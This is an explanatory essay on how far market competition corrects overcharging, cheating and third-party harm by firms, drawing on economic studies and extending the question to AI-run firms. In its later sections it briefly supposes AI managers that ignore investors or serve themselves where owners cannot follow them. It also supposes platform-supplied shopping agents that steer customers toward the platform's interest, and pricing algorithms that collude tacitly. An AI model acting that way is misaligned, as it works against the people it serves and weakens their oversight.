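# Market competition as a check on misbehaving firms once firms are run by AI

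## How competition is supposed to correct a firm that behaves badly

Market competition is the rivalry of firms for the same customers. It holds prices down and also acts as a check on conduct, because a firm that overcharges or cheats gives its customers a reason to leave and other firms a reason to enter the market. This check can work without inspectors or courts, but it requires customers who can tell a good offer from a bad one and newcomers who can afford to start. Those conditions could change, for better or worse, if AI agents came to run most firms. An AI-run firm is one in which AI agents make most operating and strategic decisions, whoever owns it. Most such agents are LLM agents, which are large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) with tools, memory and a goal, so that they act over many steps.

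### Three kinds of misbehaviour

A firm that faces little competition can charge well above its costs, let those costs rise, and keep selling outdated products. The benchmark for overcharging is the competitive price, which results when each seller chooses its most profitable price given what the others charge (economists also call it the Nash price). A price that sellers hold above that level is supracompetitive.

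A firm cheats customers or suppliers by exploiting what they do not know or cannot enforce. For example, it may hide fees, make false claims about quality, or run up bills it never intends to pay in full.

Third-party harm is damage to people who neither buy from nor sell to the firm. Pollution is the standard case.

The people a firm harms differ in how easily they can take their business elsewhere. An overcharged customer knows the price and can usually compare it with another. A cheated customer may find out late or never. Someone who lives downstream of a factory and buys nothing from it can't put pressure on it this way, because they aren't a customer.

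### Customers who leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Exit corrects a firm through its revenue. If managers notice that sales have fallen and can trace the fall to something they did, they have a reason to undo it. Hirschman thought customers should not leave too suddenly, since a firm that loses everyone in a week has no time to fix the problem.

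Any of these steps can fail. Customers may not know that the firm cheated them. They may have nowhere better to go, and Hirschman worried about customers who circulate among equally bad firms. Customers or suppliers may also be locked in, meaning that they stay because leaving is expensive rather than because the firm serves them well. A company with ten years of records in one supplier's format, for example, will tolerate a lot before it switches. Exit also does not correct harm to third parties, unless customers care enough about strangers to leave on their behalf.

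Customers' complaints ("voice") may partly correct a firm where the threat of their leaving ("exit") is weak. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) modeled complaints as part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its customers. In their model, complaints are more likely in markets with few sellers. They tested the model on tweets to major US airlines and found that people tweeted more when quality fell. The number of tweets is weak evidence that service improved, though, because it measures only complaints.

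### Challengers who enter, or could

An incumbent, a firm already established in a market, also faces pressure from challengers, which are firms that enter or expand to take its customers. In a 1982 book, the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued that if rivals can enter and leave a market cheaply enough, the threat of entry alone holds prices down. Even a single seller may then have to price as if it had competitors. They called such a market contestable.

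The threat of a challenger entering the market disciplines an incumbent under three conditions. First, entry must involve no sunk cost, which is money a firm spends to enter and cannot recover when it leaves. A failed airline's advertising is a sunk cost, but its aircraft are not, because it can sell them. Second, the challenger's technology must be equal to the incumbent's, and buyers must think its product is as good. Third, the incumbent must take longer to change its price than the challenger takes to enter. The time an incumbent takes to match a challenger's price or offer is called its response lag.

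Baumol's *Contestable Markets* (1982) explains why these conditions are enough. Suppose an incumbent charges 12 for something that costs 10 to supply, including a normal return on capital. A challenger can enter at 11.90, take the customers and collect 1.90 a unit until the incumbent cuts its price, then sell its equipment and leave. Because the challenger loses nothing by entering or leaving, even a brief opportunity is worth taking, and the incumbent can prevent entry only by charging 10 from the start. The same reasoning applies to waste. If the incumbent charges 12 and also spends 12 because its managers are idle, a challenger who can do the job for 10 has the same opportunity. Baumol concluded that neither excess profit nor unnecessary cost can last in such a market, and that with two or more sellers the price must equal marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit.

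Contestability is a remedy for overcharging and complacency. It does less to prevent cheating, because it depends on buyers being able to judge what they are getting. It does nothing to prevent harm to third parties. Baumol also presented perfect contestability as a benchmark and acknowledged that real markets rarely, if ever, reach it.

The main dispute became how far a market can fall short and still provide the benefit. Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, argued that it can hardly fall short at all. If a challenger enters a monopolist's market and sells the same product at the same cost, the two undercut each other until the price falls to cost. The challenger then has no profit from which to recover what it sank to enter. It foresees this and stays out, so the incumbent charges the full monopoly price. The result holds for any sunk cost above zero,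 however small. Steven Salop reached the same conclusion in a comment published with Willig (1991), a paper on merger policy, and added that sunk costs are the norm, especially where products differ and customers are loyal to established brands.

The prospect of fierce competition after entry can prevent entry. Baumol and Stiglitz disagree about whether the incumbent can change its price before the challenger has earned its money back. *Sunk Costs, Contestability, and the Latent Contract Market* (Stefanadis, 1999) reports that the economist Jean Tirole objected to the original theory on this ground, because prices in several industries seem to change faster than decisions about entry. In *Market Contestability in the Presence of Sunk (Entry) Costs*, Coursey, Isaac and colleagues (1984) ran laboratory markets with sunk costs that were neither zero nor prohibitive. The sunk costs weakened the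 support for strong versions of contestability, but the markets followed widely different paths, which doesn't fit Stiglitz's all-or-nothing result either.

A challenger can protect itself against an incumbent that cuts prices quickly by signing up customers before it spends anything. Baumol, Panzar and Willig themselves noted in 1983 that long contracts shelter the entrant from a price war, and that the market comes closer to being contestable as the length of the contracts approaches the life of the investment. Stefanadis argued that the possibility of such contracts can be enough, and offered American railways as an example. Houston Lighting & Power, a utility that depended on a single railway, spent $24 million on ten miles of track to reach a rival's line. After customers had completed more than a dozen such connections, railways began to offer lower rates and better service to dissuade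 others from building. Small customers, who could not pay for track, had less success.

### A simple illustration

Some arithmetic puts the conditions together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and no estimate of any real market.

Let S be the sunk cost of entry, q the number of units a day that a challenger can win, and T the incumbent's response lag in days. Let m be the incumbent's margin, the gap between its price and the cost at which the challenger could supply the same unit. The challenger enters just below the incumbent's price, so it earns roughly m on each unit. It sells q units a day for T days. Then the incumbent responds, the price falls to cost, and the challenger earns nothing more. Its total earnings are m × q × T, and entry pays only if they exceed S. The highest margin an incumbent can hold without attracting entry is therefore

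m* = S/(qT).

If S = 20,000, q = 500 and T = 30, the challenger sells 15,000 units before the incumbent responds, and m* is about 1.33 per unit. An incumbent with a margin of 1.30 is therefore safe, but if its margin were 1.40, a challenger could enter and make a profit of 1,000.

Keeping q at 500 and varying the other two quantities gives the following.

| Sunk cost S | Response lag T | Highest safe margin m* |
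|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30 days | 1.33 |
| 2,000 | 30 days | 0.13 |
| 20,000 | 1 day | 40.00 |
| 2,000 | 1 day | 4.00 |

AI could lower both S and T, so making firms cheaper to start would not necessarily make them easier to discipline. Agents that build a new firm's software and marketing in days would shrink S, and agents that watch every rival's price around the clock would shrink T. In the bottom row, entry costs a tenth as much, but the incumbent can hold three times its original margin because it responds thirty times faster.

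The formula also covers both sides of the older dispute. In Baumol's case, S is zero, so the safe margin is zero however quickly the incumbent reacts, as long as its reaction is not instantaneous. In Stiglitz's case, S is positive and T approaches zero, so m* rises above any margin the incumbent would want, because above the monopoly price it loses more from lower sales than it gains from charging more per unit. The threat of entry then has no effect on the price.

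It leaves out several things. A challenger with year-long contracts effectively has a T of 365 days, which lowers the safe margin to about 0.11 even with the original sunk cost. Salop pointed out that a challenger that deliberately stays small may provoke no response, since the incumbent would lose more by cutting its price to everyone than by giving up a few customers. Prices then fall only partway. Entry also takes time, and a slow entrant gives the incumbent warning. Stiglitz noted that instead of fighting a price war, the incumbent and entrant may settle into tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Entry would then earn the challenger a good profit but do little for customers.

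### Selection among firms

Exit and entry correct a firm by giving somebody a reason to act differently, but selection can work even if nobody acts differently. In selection, some firms grow and others shrink or close, so the conduct of the survivors becomes more common. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long all the remaining traffic is on that road, although no driver planned this or changed course. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive, whatever they were trying to do, and those that make losses disappear. An economist can therefore predict that the mix of firms will change without predicting that any single firm will change its conduct.

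Alchian's account implies some limits on what competition can correct. A firm has only to do better than its actual rivals, so a lazy firm can prosper if its rivals are lazier. Selection also depends on firms behaving differently, and they would differ little if they all ran the same AI model on much the same instructions. A more troubling limit is that selection removes misbehaviour only where it loses money. A firm that profits by cheating, or by emptying its waste into a river, survives as easily as one that profits by good service.

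Schumpeter (1950), in *Creative Destruction*, also treated capitalism as an evolutionary process. He thought competition through new products and methods mattered more than competition on price, so a complacent incumbent also risks losing to a firm that never undercuts it but makes its product obsolete. But Stiglitz observed that research spending is mostly sunk, so the entry problem is especially severe for challengers who innovate.

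### What counts as an AI-run firm

Firms can hand decisions to machines to varying degrees. At the low end, software sets prices and people decide everything else. Such a firm is not AI-run, but pricing software matters here because it has competed in real markets for years. At the next level, staff consult AI in their daily work, and beyond that, agents carry out whole functions under a human manager. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (July 2026) described customer support and coding as work that AI already ran. Hill (2026), in *Small Business Owners Are Replacing Entire Teams With AI*, reported on founders who manage teams of agents that oversee all their operations.

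There is also an open-source program, Paperclip, for arranging agents as a company. It gives them an organisation chart, goals and budgets, and makes work wait for approval at set points. Ganglani (2026) spent a weekend trying to build a "zero-human" company with it and concluded in *Paperclip AI Review 2026* that the company still needed a human.

A firm becomes AI-run when AI agents take over the manager's job. Skyfall AI, a start-up, planned to buy a business and put an AI chief executive in charge of pricing, marketing, support, finance and operations, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *У США хочуть довірити ШІ керування реальною компанією* (2026). *Looking back from 2041*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum explicitly presented as a scenario and not a prediction, describes two further stages: firms with a human board but no human managers, and finally firms that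 no person controls even in theory. In that scenario, the first corporations without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks.

In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, Benedict (2025) wrote in June 2025 that organisations able to run sophisticated operations by themselves did not yet exist, and cited a simulated software company in which the best AI model finished 24 per cent of its tasks. By November 2026, Skyfall's system, Steve-001, was running three real businesses that the company had bought (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). AI-run firms therefore exist, as small ventures with human owners. No market yet consists mainly of them, so predictions about such a market have to draw on experiments, pricing software and the record of firms run by people.

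### Four views

Predictions about how AI will affect competition fall into four broad views. The optimistic view is that AI strengthens competition by making firms cheap to start and offers easy to compare. A second view is that AI-run firms will collude, keeping prices up without any agreement, so customers who switch sellers will find much the same price. A third is that the leading firms will become impossible to displace because no challenger can match their advantages in data, computing power or speed of response. The fourth is that competition will stay fierce but reward misconduct, since a firm that cheats or pollutes without losing customers can undercut one that does neither.

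## How well competition has corrected firms run by people

Judging whether AI would strengthen or weaken competition requires knowing how well competition corrects firms run by people. It has worked well against high prices and complacent management, had mixed results against cheating, and worked poorly against harm to third parties.

### High prices

Airlines once looked like a natural example of a contestable market, because a carrier can move its aircraft elsewhere if a new route fails. To test whether the threat of entry lowers prices, researchers need routes that a rival is likely to enter but has not yet entered. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, found such routes by following the growth of Southwest Airlines, a US discount carrier. When Southwest served the airports at both ends of a route but did not yet fly between them, the chance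 that it would start in the next quarter was 18.5 per cent, about 70 times the chance when it served only one end. The economists examined the fares of seven major airlines on 704 routes that Southwest was likely to enter, using data from 1993 to 2004.

By the quarter in which Southwest began serving both airports on a route, the incumbents' average fares were 17 per cent below their level two to three years earlier. After Southwest had flown the route for some time, they were 29 per cent below that level. More than half of Southwest's effect on fares therefore came before it flew the route. The cuts began about nine months before Southwest reached the second airport, probably because it announced new airports months ahead and insiders heard even sooner.

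Falling costs at the airports could have produced the same pattern, so Goolsbee and Syverson also tracked fares from those airports to places that Southwest did not serve. After they adjusted for those fares, the incumbents' fares were still down 15 per cent. The cuts were also narrow. When Southwest threatened a route from Chicago's Midway airport, for example, airlines did not lower fares to the same destination from O'Hare, across the city.

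These results support only a modest version of contestability. If the possibility of entry by any airline had already held fares at cost, incumbents would have had little room to cut them when Southwest came near, and fares would not have fallen further when it arrived. The results also don't fit Stiglitz's argument that the threat of entry is empty. Airlines can change fares almost at once, so by that reasoning incumbents had no need to react until Southwest was flying the route.

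It is less clear why the incumbents gave up revenue early, but they may have hoped to keep Southwest out. On 223 other routes, Southwest announced its flights in advance and started them as soon as it reached the second airport, so low fares were very unlikely to deter it. Incumbents made no significant early cuts on those routes, which suggests that deterrence was the motive elsewhere, but the data were too limited to establish a difference between the two groups. If deterrence was the aim, it mostly failed, because Southwest had entered 533 of the 704 threatened routes by the end of 2004. The airlines may also have wanted to make passengers loyal before Southwest arrived, for instance through frequent-flyer schemes. In that case, passengers would have gained at first but become harder for the next challenger to win.

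Southwest was also an unusually credible threat. It nearly tripled its revenue and added 22 airports over the period, and its rivals could anticipate its entry. An unknown start-up would probably not have the same effect on prices before it had sold anything.

### Complacent management

Competition can also affect how well a firm is run. Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored the firms on practices such as setting targets and rewarding good work. Poor management was more common where competition was weak. This comparison does not show whether rivals pushed managers to improve or drove the worst-run firms out of business.

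Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, came closer to isolating a cause. They studied what happened after many US states passed laws in the 1980s and early 1990s that made hostile takeovers harder. A hostile buyer often replaces the managers, so the laws made managers' jobs safer. In industries with little competition, profitability then fell, while wages and overheads rose. In competitive industries, the laws had no significant effect, which suggests that competition kept managers alert even after the threat of takeover weakened.

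That result deserves some caution, because many researchers have used the same laws to study many different outcomes. If researchers test a hundred effects that do not exist, about five will look significant by chance at the usual threshold. In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues found that many significant results from the takeover laws, and from another much-used experiment, disappear after a correction for the number of tests.

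Competition can also raise standards through selection, as Alchian described. Output per worker in US retailing grew substantially in the 1990s, and Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* that virtually all of the growth came from new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. The stores that stayed open contributed almost nothing. New branches of large national chains contributed disproportionately, often replacing single-store businesses, so many of the successful challengers were already big companies.

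Higher productivity does not prove that shoppers paid less or got better service. But if AI-run firms resemble these stores, competition will correct them mainly by replacing them, so whether new firms can open and failing ones can close will matter more than whether an existing firm's AI agents learn from lost sales.

### Cheating

A firm that misstates its accounts deceives the investors, lenders and suppliers who rely on them. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 cases that US authorities brought for this offence between 1978 and 2002. On average, the firms lost 38 per cent of their market value when news of the misstatement came out.

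Part of that loss only corrected a share price that false accounts had inflated. Karpoff and colleagues subtracted this part, along with fines and the settlement of investors' lawsuits. They attributed the remaining two-thirds of the loss to lost reputation, meaning that investors expected the firm to lose sales or to pay more for credit and supplies. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $0.36 came from legal penalties and $2.71 from lost reputation. The reputation figure is what remains after subtracting the other items, so it also includes costs such as the time managers spent on the investigation. But it remained far larger than the legal penalties when the economists changed their assumptions about the other items.

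The study covers only firms that the authorities caught. As a rough illustration, suppose a dollar of false value is worth a dollar to the firm until someone discovers it, when the firm loses that dollar and another $3.08. Cheating would then be profitable on average if the chance of discovery were below about 25 per cent. Nobody knows the true chance. Karpoff and colleagues counted about 40 enforcement actions for every 100 firms that corrected their published accounts, but that comparison leaves out firms whose false accounts never came to light.

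The study also doesn't compare firms that have many rivals with firms that have few, so it measures how harshly a firm's business partners punish cheating but not what competition adds. The research described in *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, does make that comparison. Firms that engaged in misconduct later did worse in their product markets, but the effect was significant only where they faced competitive pressure. This fits the idea that customers punish a firm by leaving, which requires another firm to buy from. But the result doesn't establish that the effect was larger under competition, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two effects are similar in size.

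Misconduct is harder for competition to correct in financial advice, because many of the customers are ordinary savers who can't easily judge what they buy. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, assembled the records of about 1.2 million US advisers registered at some point between 2005 and 2015. About one in thirteen had a record of misconduct, counting only regulatory offences, criminal offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour. The median settlement was $40,000, and settlements cost the industry almost half a billion dollars a year.

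Employers punished misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed it lost their jobs, and those who left tended to wait longer for new work. But 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, typically at firms that paid less, already employed more advisers with misconduct records, and were less likely to dismiss anyone for a new offence. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the published version of the study, reports that roughly a third of advisers with records were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

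Anyone could look up these records, so customers could have prevented much of the harm by avoiding past offenders. Egan and colleagues think many customers did not know the records existed or could not interpret them. In their account, some firms kept a clean reputation and served customers who checked, while others specialised in misconduct and served customers who did not. About one adviser in thirty-six had a misconduct record at USAA Financial Advisors, compared with more than one in seven at Oppenheimer & Co. Misconduct was also more common at firms with retail clients and in counties with elderly or less educated populations. The economists call this evidence suggestive, but it does show that firms with poor records can survive for years beside firms with good ones.

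The difference from the accounting cases is probably due to who follows the news of misconduct. When authorities accuse a listed company of false accounting, professional investors and lenders read about it and act within days, and even shareholders who weren't paying attention lose money as the share price falls. An adviser's misconduct matters to a few hundred households, and each would have to look it up separately.

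### Third-party harm

Competition can increase harm to third parties when customers benefit from the misconduct. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests that licensed stations in New York State carried out between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations could compete on leniency but not on price. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no part in the transaction.

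Most stations also repair cars, so a loyal customer is worth far more than the test fee. Servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the following year. A station that tested honestly therefore risked losing profitable business to a more lenient competitor.

Bennett and colleagues compared stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and area. The table uses several of their analyses to show how much the pass rate changed with each additional rival.

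| Tests | Change in pass rate per extra rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 |
| Cars of model year 2000 or older | +0.25 |
| Cars of model year 2001 or newer | about 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | no significant change |

The difference between older and newer cars is the best evidence that stations were cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets some of the computer's self-checks to incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars up to model year 2000 and only one for newer cars, so older cars could pass more easily after their codes were cleared. Having more rivals nearby raised a station's pass rate only for the older cars. If competition had led to better repairs instead, the pass rate for newer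 cars should have risen too.

Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby, because they had no customers to lose. The results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to change stations, fit the same explanation.

New stations responded most strongly to competition, becoming more lenient when they had to win customers from other stations. A new station has few regular customers and can't offer an introductory discount when the state fixes the price. About 40 per cent of new stations closed within a year, and another 34 per cent in the year after that. New stations without a rival nearby were stricter than established ones, so the leniency wasn't simply due to newcomers being less honest.

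Each extra rival had a small effect. About 93 per cent of cars passed, and by the simplest estimate, one more competitor led a station to pass about one in every hundred cars it would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times this average effect. Studies of an older type of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Competition therefore probably added to a problem that had other causes. Official checks did not end the problem. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

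Leniency also responded to competition differently from how prices did. Bennett and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss, which found that extra competitors made almost no further difference to firms' behaviour once a market had three to five firms. Leniency kept rising up to about the sixth competitor. So another entrant to a market that already has several firms may lower standards while doing little more to reduce prices.

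Fixed prices might have caused the leniency in New York, since stations had few other ways to compete. But carmakers set their own prices, and Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found they also cheated more where competition was fiercer. The research measured competition by each maker's market share and the number of similar models a buyer could choose. It used emissions measured on the road, because Volkswagen had installed devices that recognised laboratory tests and changed how the car ran. The finding comes from statistical models of the industry, not an experiment, but it makes fixed prices a less likely explanation for what happened in New York.

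Reputation also gives little protection against environmental violations. Karpoff and colleagues measured large losses of reputation for false accounting, but noted that firms do not suffer such losses for environmental violations. They cite the explanation that the people harmed do not do business with the firm.

### The pattern and its exceptions

Competition has worked best where the customer was the victim and could detect the misconduct. An airline passenger knows the fare, and a lender who learns of false accounts can charge more or refuse to lend. Many clients of dishonest financial advisers were victims but could not tell, or did not check. Drivers with polluting cars knew what they were getting from emissions-testing stations, but they were not the victims. The threat of losing customers affected the stations as strongly as it did the airlines, but it pushed them to pass cars illegally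 because that was what these drivers wanted.

The airline study shows that, besides these two conditions, customers need a better alternative, or the firm must expect one to appear soon. Passengers knew what they were paying before Southwest came near, but their fares were still well above what the incumbents later accepted.

Competition removes a dishonest firm only if enough of its own customers look at the evidence and act on it, so making the evidence available is not enough. The financial advisers' records were public, and a careful customer could have known. Customers who check can protect themselves by choosing honest firms, but the others remain unprotected if dishonest firms can survive on their business.

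The victim does not always have to be a customer. The research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. This extends the rule to workers, who also deal with the firm directly and can leave it. The same firms also tended to tie executives' pay to environmental and social goals, which is harder to reconcile with the rule. But these pay terms are promises about conduct, whereas the New York and carmaker studies looked at what firms did.

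Some misconduct helps the paying customer at the expense of people who rely on the firm's word. Companies pay agencies to rate the bonds they issue, and investors use the ratings. When a third agency entered the market, ratings rose, according to research by Becker and Milbourn that Bennett and colleagues summarise. Investors could in principle notice the inflated ratings, but the issuers chose the agency. In this market, as in vehicle testing, the firm is supposed to check its own customer, and competition weakens its reason to be strict.

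Competition can also encourage dishonesty that does little damage. In a study by Snyder that Bennett and colleagues describe, US liver-transplant centres exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list. Competition made this more common. But because rival centres exaggerated too, the livers went to much the same patients as they would have if every centre had been honest.

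Weak competition does not remedy harm to third parties, however. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks that hold the fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left more boot space, which buyers value, but meant less fluid per mile and more pollution. The firms harmed outsiders by cooperating, and customers preferred the space whether or not the firms competed.

If AI made it easier for customers to compare firms and switch between them, the effect would therefore depend on the kind of misbehaviour. Firms would find it harder to keep overcharging. They would also find it harder to cheat customers, provided customers or their software checked firms' records as well as their prices. But emissions-testing stations would be under more pressure to pass dirty cars, because drivers could find the most lenient station more quickly.

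## The case that AI makes competition a stronger check

Competition often fails to correct misbehaving firms because competing with them or switching away from them takes effort. Few people can challenge an established firm because hiring and training a team is expensive, and customers stay with their current firm because comparing every offer takes hours. Optimists expect AI to make both challenging a firm and comparing offers much easier, so that incumbents face more challengers and better-informed customers.

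### Cheaper entry

*What fully automated firms will look like*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes companies in which AIs do every job. The essay assumes AIs that can do almost anything a person can, and Patel was only "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such firms would work. Firms today struggle to find and train talented people, but once one AI does a job well, its owner can copy it and pay only for the computing power each copy uses. The owner can also copy a team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once.

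Copying AI workers would lower sunk costs in particular. A start-up that fails can't recover what it spent on recruiting and training people, but it can almost immediately stop renting the computing power its AI workers run on.

Under the earlier formula, the highest margin an incumbent can hold without attracting a challenger is m* = S/(qT). Suppose copying a team cuts the sunk cost S from 20,000 to 1,000, while the challenger still wins 500 units a day (q) and the incumbent takes 30 days to respond (T). The safe margin falls from 1.33 to about 0.07. If the product costs 10 to supply, the most the incumbent can safely charge falls from 11.33 to 10.07. If the incumbent also responded twenty times faster, the safe margin would return to 1.33.

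A newcomer also has to know what to charge. *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?* (Gardner and Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that pricing software helps small firms set prices. Most of them can't afford to develop a modern pricing system, but they can pay for a service that offers one.

Copying doesn't lower every cost of entry. Patel expects data and intellectual property to become more valuable as labour becomes easy to copy. In the essay's example, General Motors could clone the equivalent of Tesla's engineers and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving records behind it. A twentyfold fall in sunk cost is therefore most plausible where a new firm mainly needs skilled work, as in software or marketing, and much less plausible where it also needs a factory, a licence or years of data.

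### Customers with their own agents

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) considers markets in which AI agents search, negotiate and buy on people's behalf. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because using a market has costs, such as those of finding prices, agreeing terms and checking that the other side delivers. An agent can do much of this for the price of some computing power. It can read every review, negotiate with many sellers at once and start bargaining over a summer rental eighteen months ahead. Through an agent, someone who buys a home once a decade could draw on what was learned from millions of other transactions.

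Shahidi and colleagues think the case for agents is perhaps strongest in markets where firms profit from customers' mistakes. Many people, for example, choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and an agent could choose better. Agents should also be harder to sway with uninformative advertising. Sales would then depend more on quality and value, so a firm whose product got worse would lose revenue sooner.

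Agents could also make cheating harder. If every saver's agent looked up financial advisers' public misconduct records, for example, dishonest firms could no longer survive on customers who don't check.

Better-informed customers raise q in the formula. In the table's illustration, which again uses invented numbers, agents raise q from 500 to 2,000 and the response lag stays at 30 days.

| Situation | Sunk cost S | Units won per day q | Highest safe margin m* |
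|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | 500 | 1.33 |
| Cheaper entry only | 1,000 | 500 | 0.07 |
| Faster switching only | 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |
| Both | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.02 |

Faster switching helps even in markets where entry stays expensive, because a challenger that must build a factory can recover the cost sooner if customers' AI agents find its product on the first day.

Obadia (2026), in a research programme for the British funding agency ARIA, wrote that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of coordination, and envisaged agents that faithfully represent people. But how faithfully an agent represents someone may depend on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring from agents that a shopping platform provides. A customer's own agent can carry their preferences from one site to another, which weakens lock-in. A platform's agent may work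 better on that platform, but it can steer customers towards the offers that earn the platform most and ignore sellers elsewhere. Platforms might also refuse to deal with outside agents.

Price differences between sellers largely persisted after the arrival of the internet, although many economists expected easier search to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues suggest one reason is that searching still took people's time, which became more valuable as they became more productive. Agents would remove that obstacle, but sellers could still make their prices harder to compare, as some did online. Where products differ, better search can even raise prices, because a customer who has found exactly the right product is less willing to accept a substitute.

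### Faster selection

Competition can also replace bad firms with better ones, as it did in US retailing in the 1990s. This is slow partly because nobody can copy a good firm exactly. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that exceptional corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, who are not interchangeable parts. Retail chains are a partial exception, since each new branch repeats a format that already works. An AI-run firm could copy its workers, their knowledge and their ways of working together.

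Copying could greatly shorten the time well-run firms need to win a market. Suppose they start with 1 per cent of the market, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's rises by 10 per cent a year. They would need about 48 years to win half the market. If copying let that ratio double every year, they would need less than seven years.

Fast copying might also leave customers with fewer firms to choose from. Patel asks why the first fully automated company would buy anything from other companies if it could create a team of its own for every task. In Coase's theory, firms grow as coordination inside them becomes cheaper, and Patel expects AI-run firms to become much larger than today's.

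Patel doesn't think one firm would inevitably absorb the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans need the outside test of profits and losses, and a company that grows too large may drift away from what customers want. This limit protects customers only if they can still buy from another firm when the large one serves them badly. AI would make it cheaper to do work in-house, but it would also make it cheaper to deal with other firms, which favours buying from specialists. The size of firms would depend on which cost fell further.

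### A reward for undercutting cartels

Sellers that keep prices high together give outsiders a reason to enter. If they charge 12 for a product that costs 10 to supply, then with the original values of q and T, a challenger that enters just below 12 earns about 30,000 before they respond. Its profit is about 10,000 if entry costs 20,000, and about 29,000 if entry costs 1,000. Entry becomes profitable again whenever the sellers raise their prices again, so driving out one challenger does not end the threat.

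Gardner and Londoño use this reasoning to argue that pricing algorithms can sustain collusion only in markets that already discourage competition. They accept that algorithms could help cartel members more quickly catch one another cutting prices. But they think this matters mainly where supply is limited or entry is difficult, because elsewhere there are too many competitors to coordinate. They also note that the higher the barriers to entry, the further prices must rise before a newcomer will invest, which is the relation between S and m* in the formula. Their example of a protected market is rental housing, where zoning laws keep out competing landlords.

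The International Center for Law & Economics similarly argued that algorithms seem to amplify a market's existing features. In its view, coordination is more likely in concentrated markets with high barriers to entry and similar products, but human managers could already collude tacitly there. According to Gardner and Londoño, laboratory studies support the view that entry matters, because collusion between algorithms weakened most when new competitors could arrive at random.

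The argument depends on newcomers wanting to undercut the incumbents. Stiglitz raised the possibility that they would collude with the incumbents instead, and a newcomer that uses the same AI model as its rivals might find tacit collusion especially easy. Gardner and Londoño would rather remove barriers to entry than launch more investigations, but they do not treat open entry as a complete substitute for antitrust law.

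### Hanson's argument from law and liability

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that competition, liability and law can restrain AI systems as they restrain companies. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) observed that people mostly help and harm one another through relationships such as employment and tenancy, where the option of going elsewhere limits the harm. If AIs took over some of these roles, they would face competing AIs, and people would have AI advisers. He added that companies and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual, and that people don't seem much worse off as a result.

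Hanson gives as one example an AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars. If it stopped picking up passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm and ignored its investors could do more damage before they cut off its resources. But human managers sometimes defy owners too, and Hanson thought existing methods of control were usually enough. The owners would also bear most of the loss, so they would have strong reason to prevent it.

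Patel is less confident about the owners, expecting them to know almost nothing about the business compared with the AI in charge. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson accepted that AI managers might serve themselves when owners can't follow what they do. But he argued that economic research did not support the idea that the problem grows with the gap in intelligence.

Hanson proposed dealing with harm to outsiders by extending liability law where necessary and perhaps requiring firms to carry insurance. He thought competition rarely makes firms pollute or cheat customers in ways the customers can't see, but the records of US financial advisers and emissions-testing stations suggest otherwise. His argument therefore depends heavily on liability.

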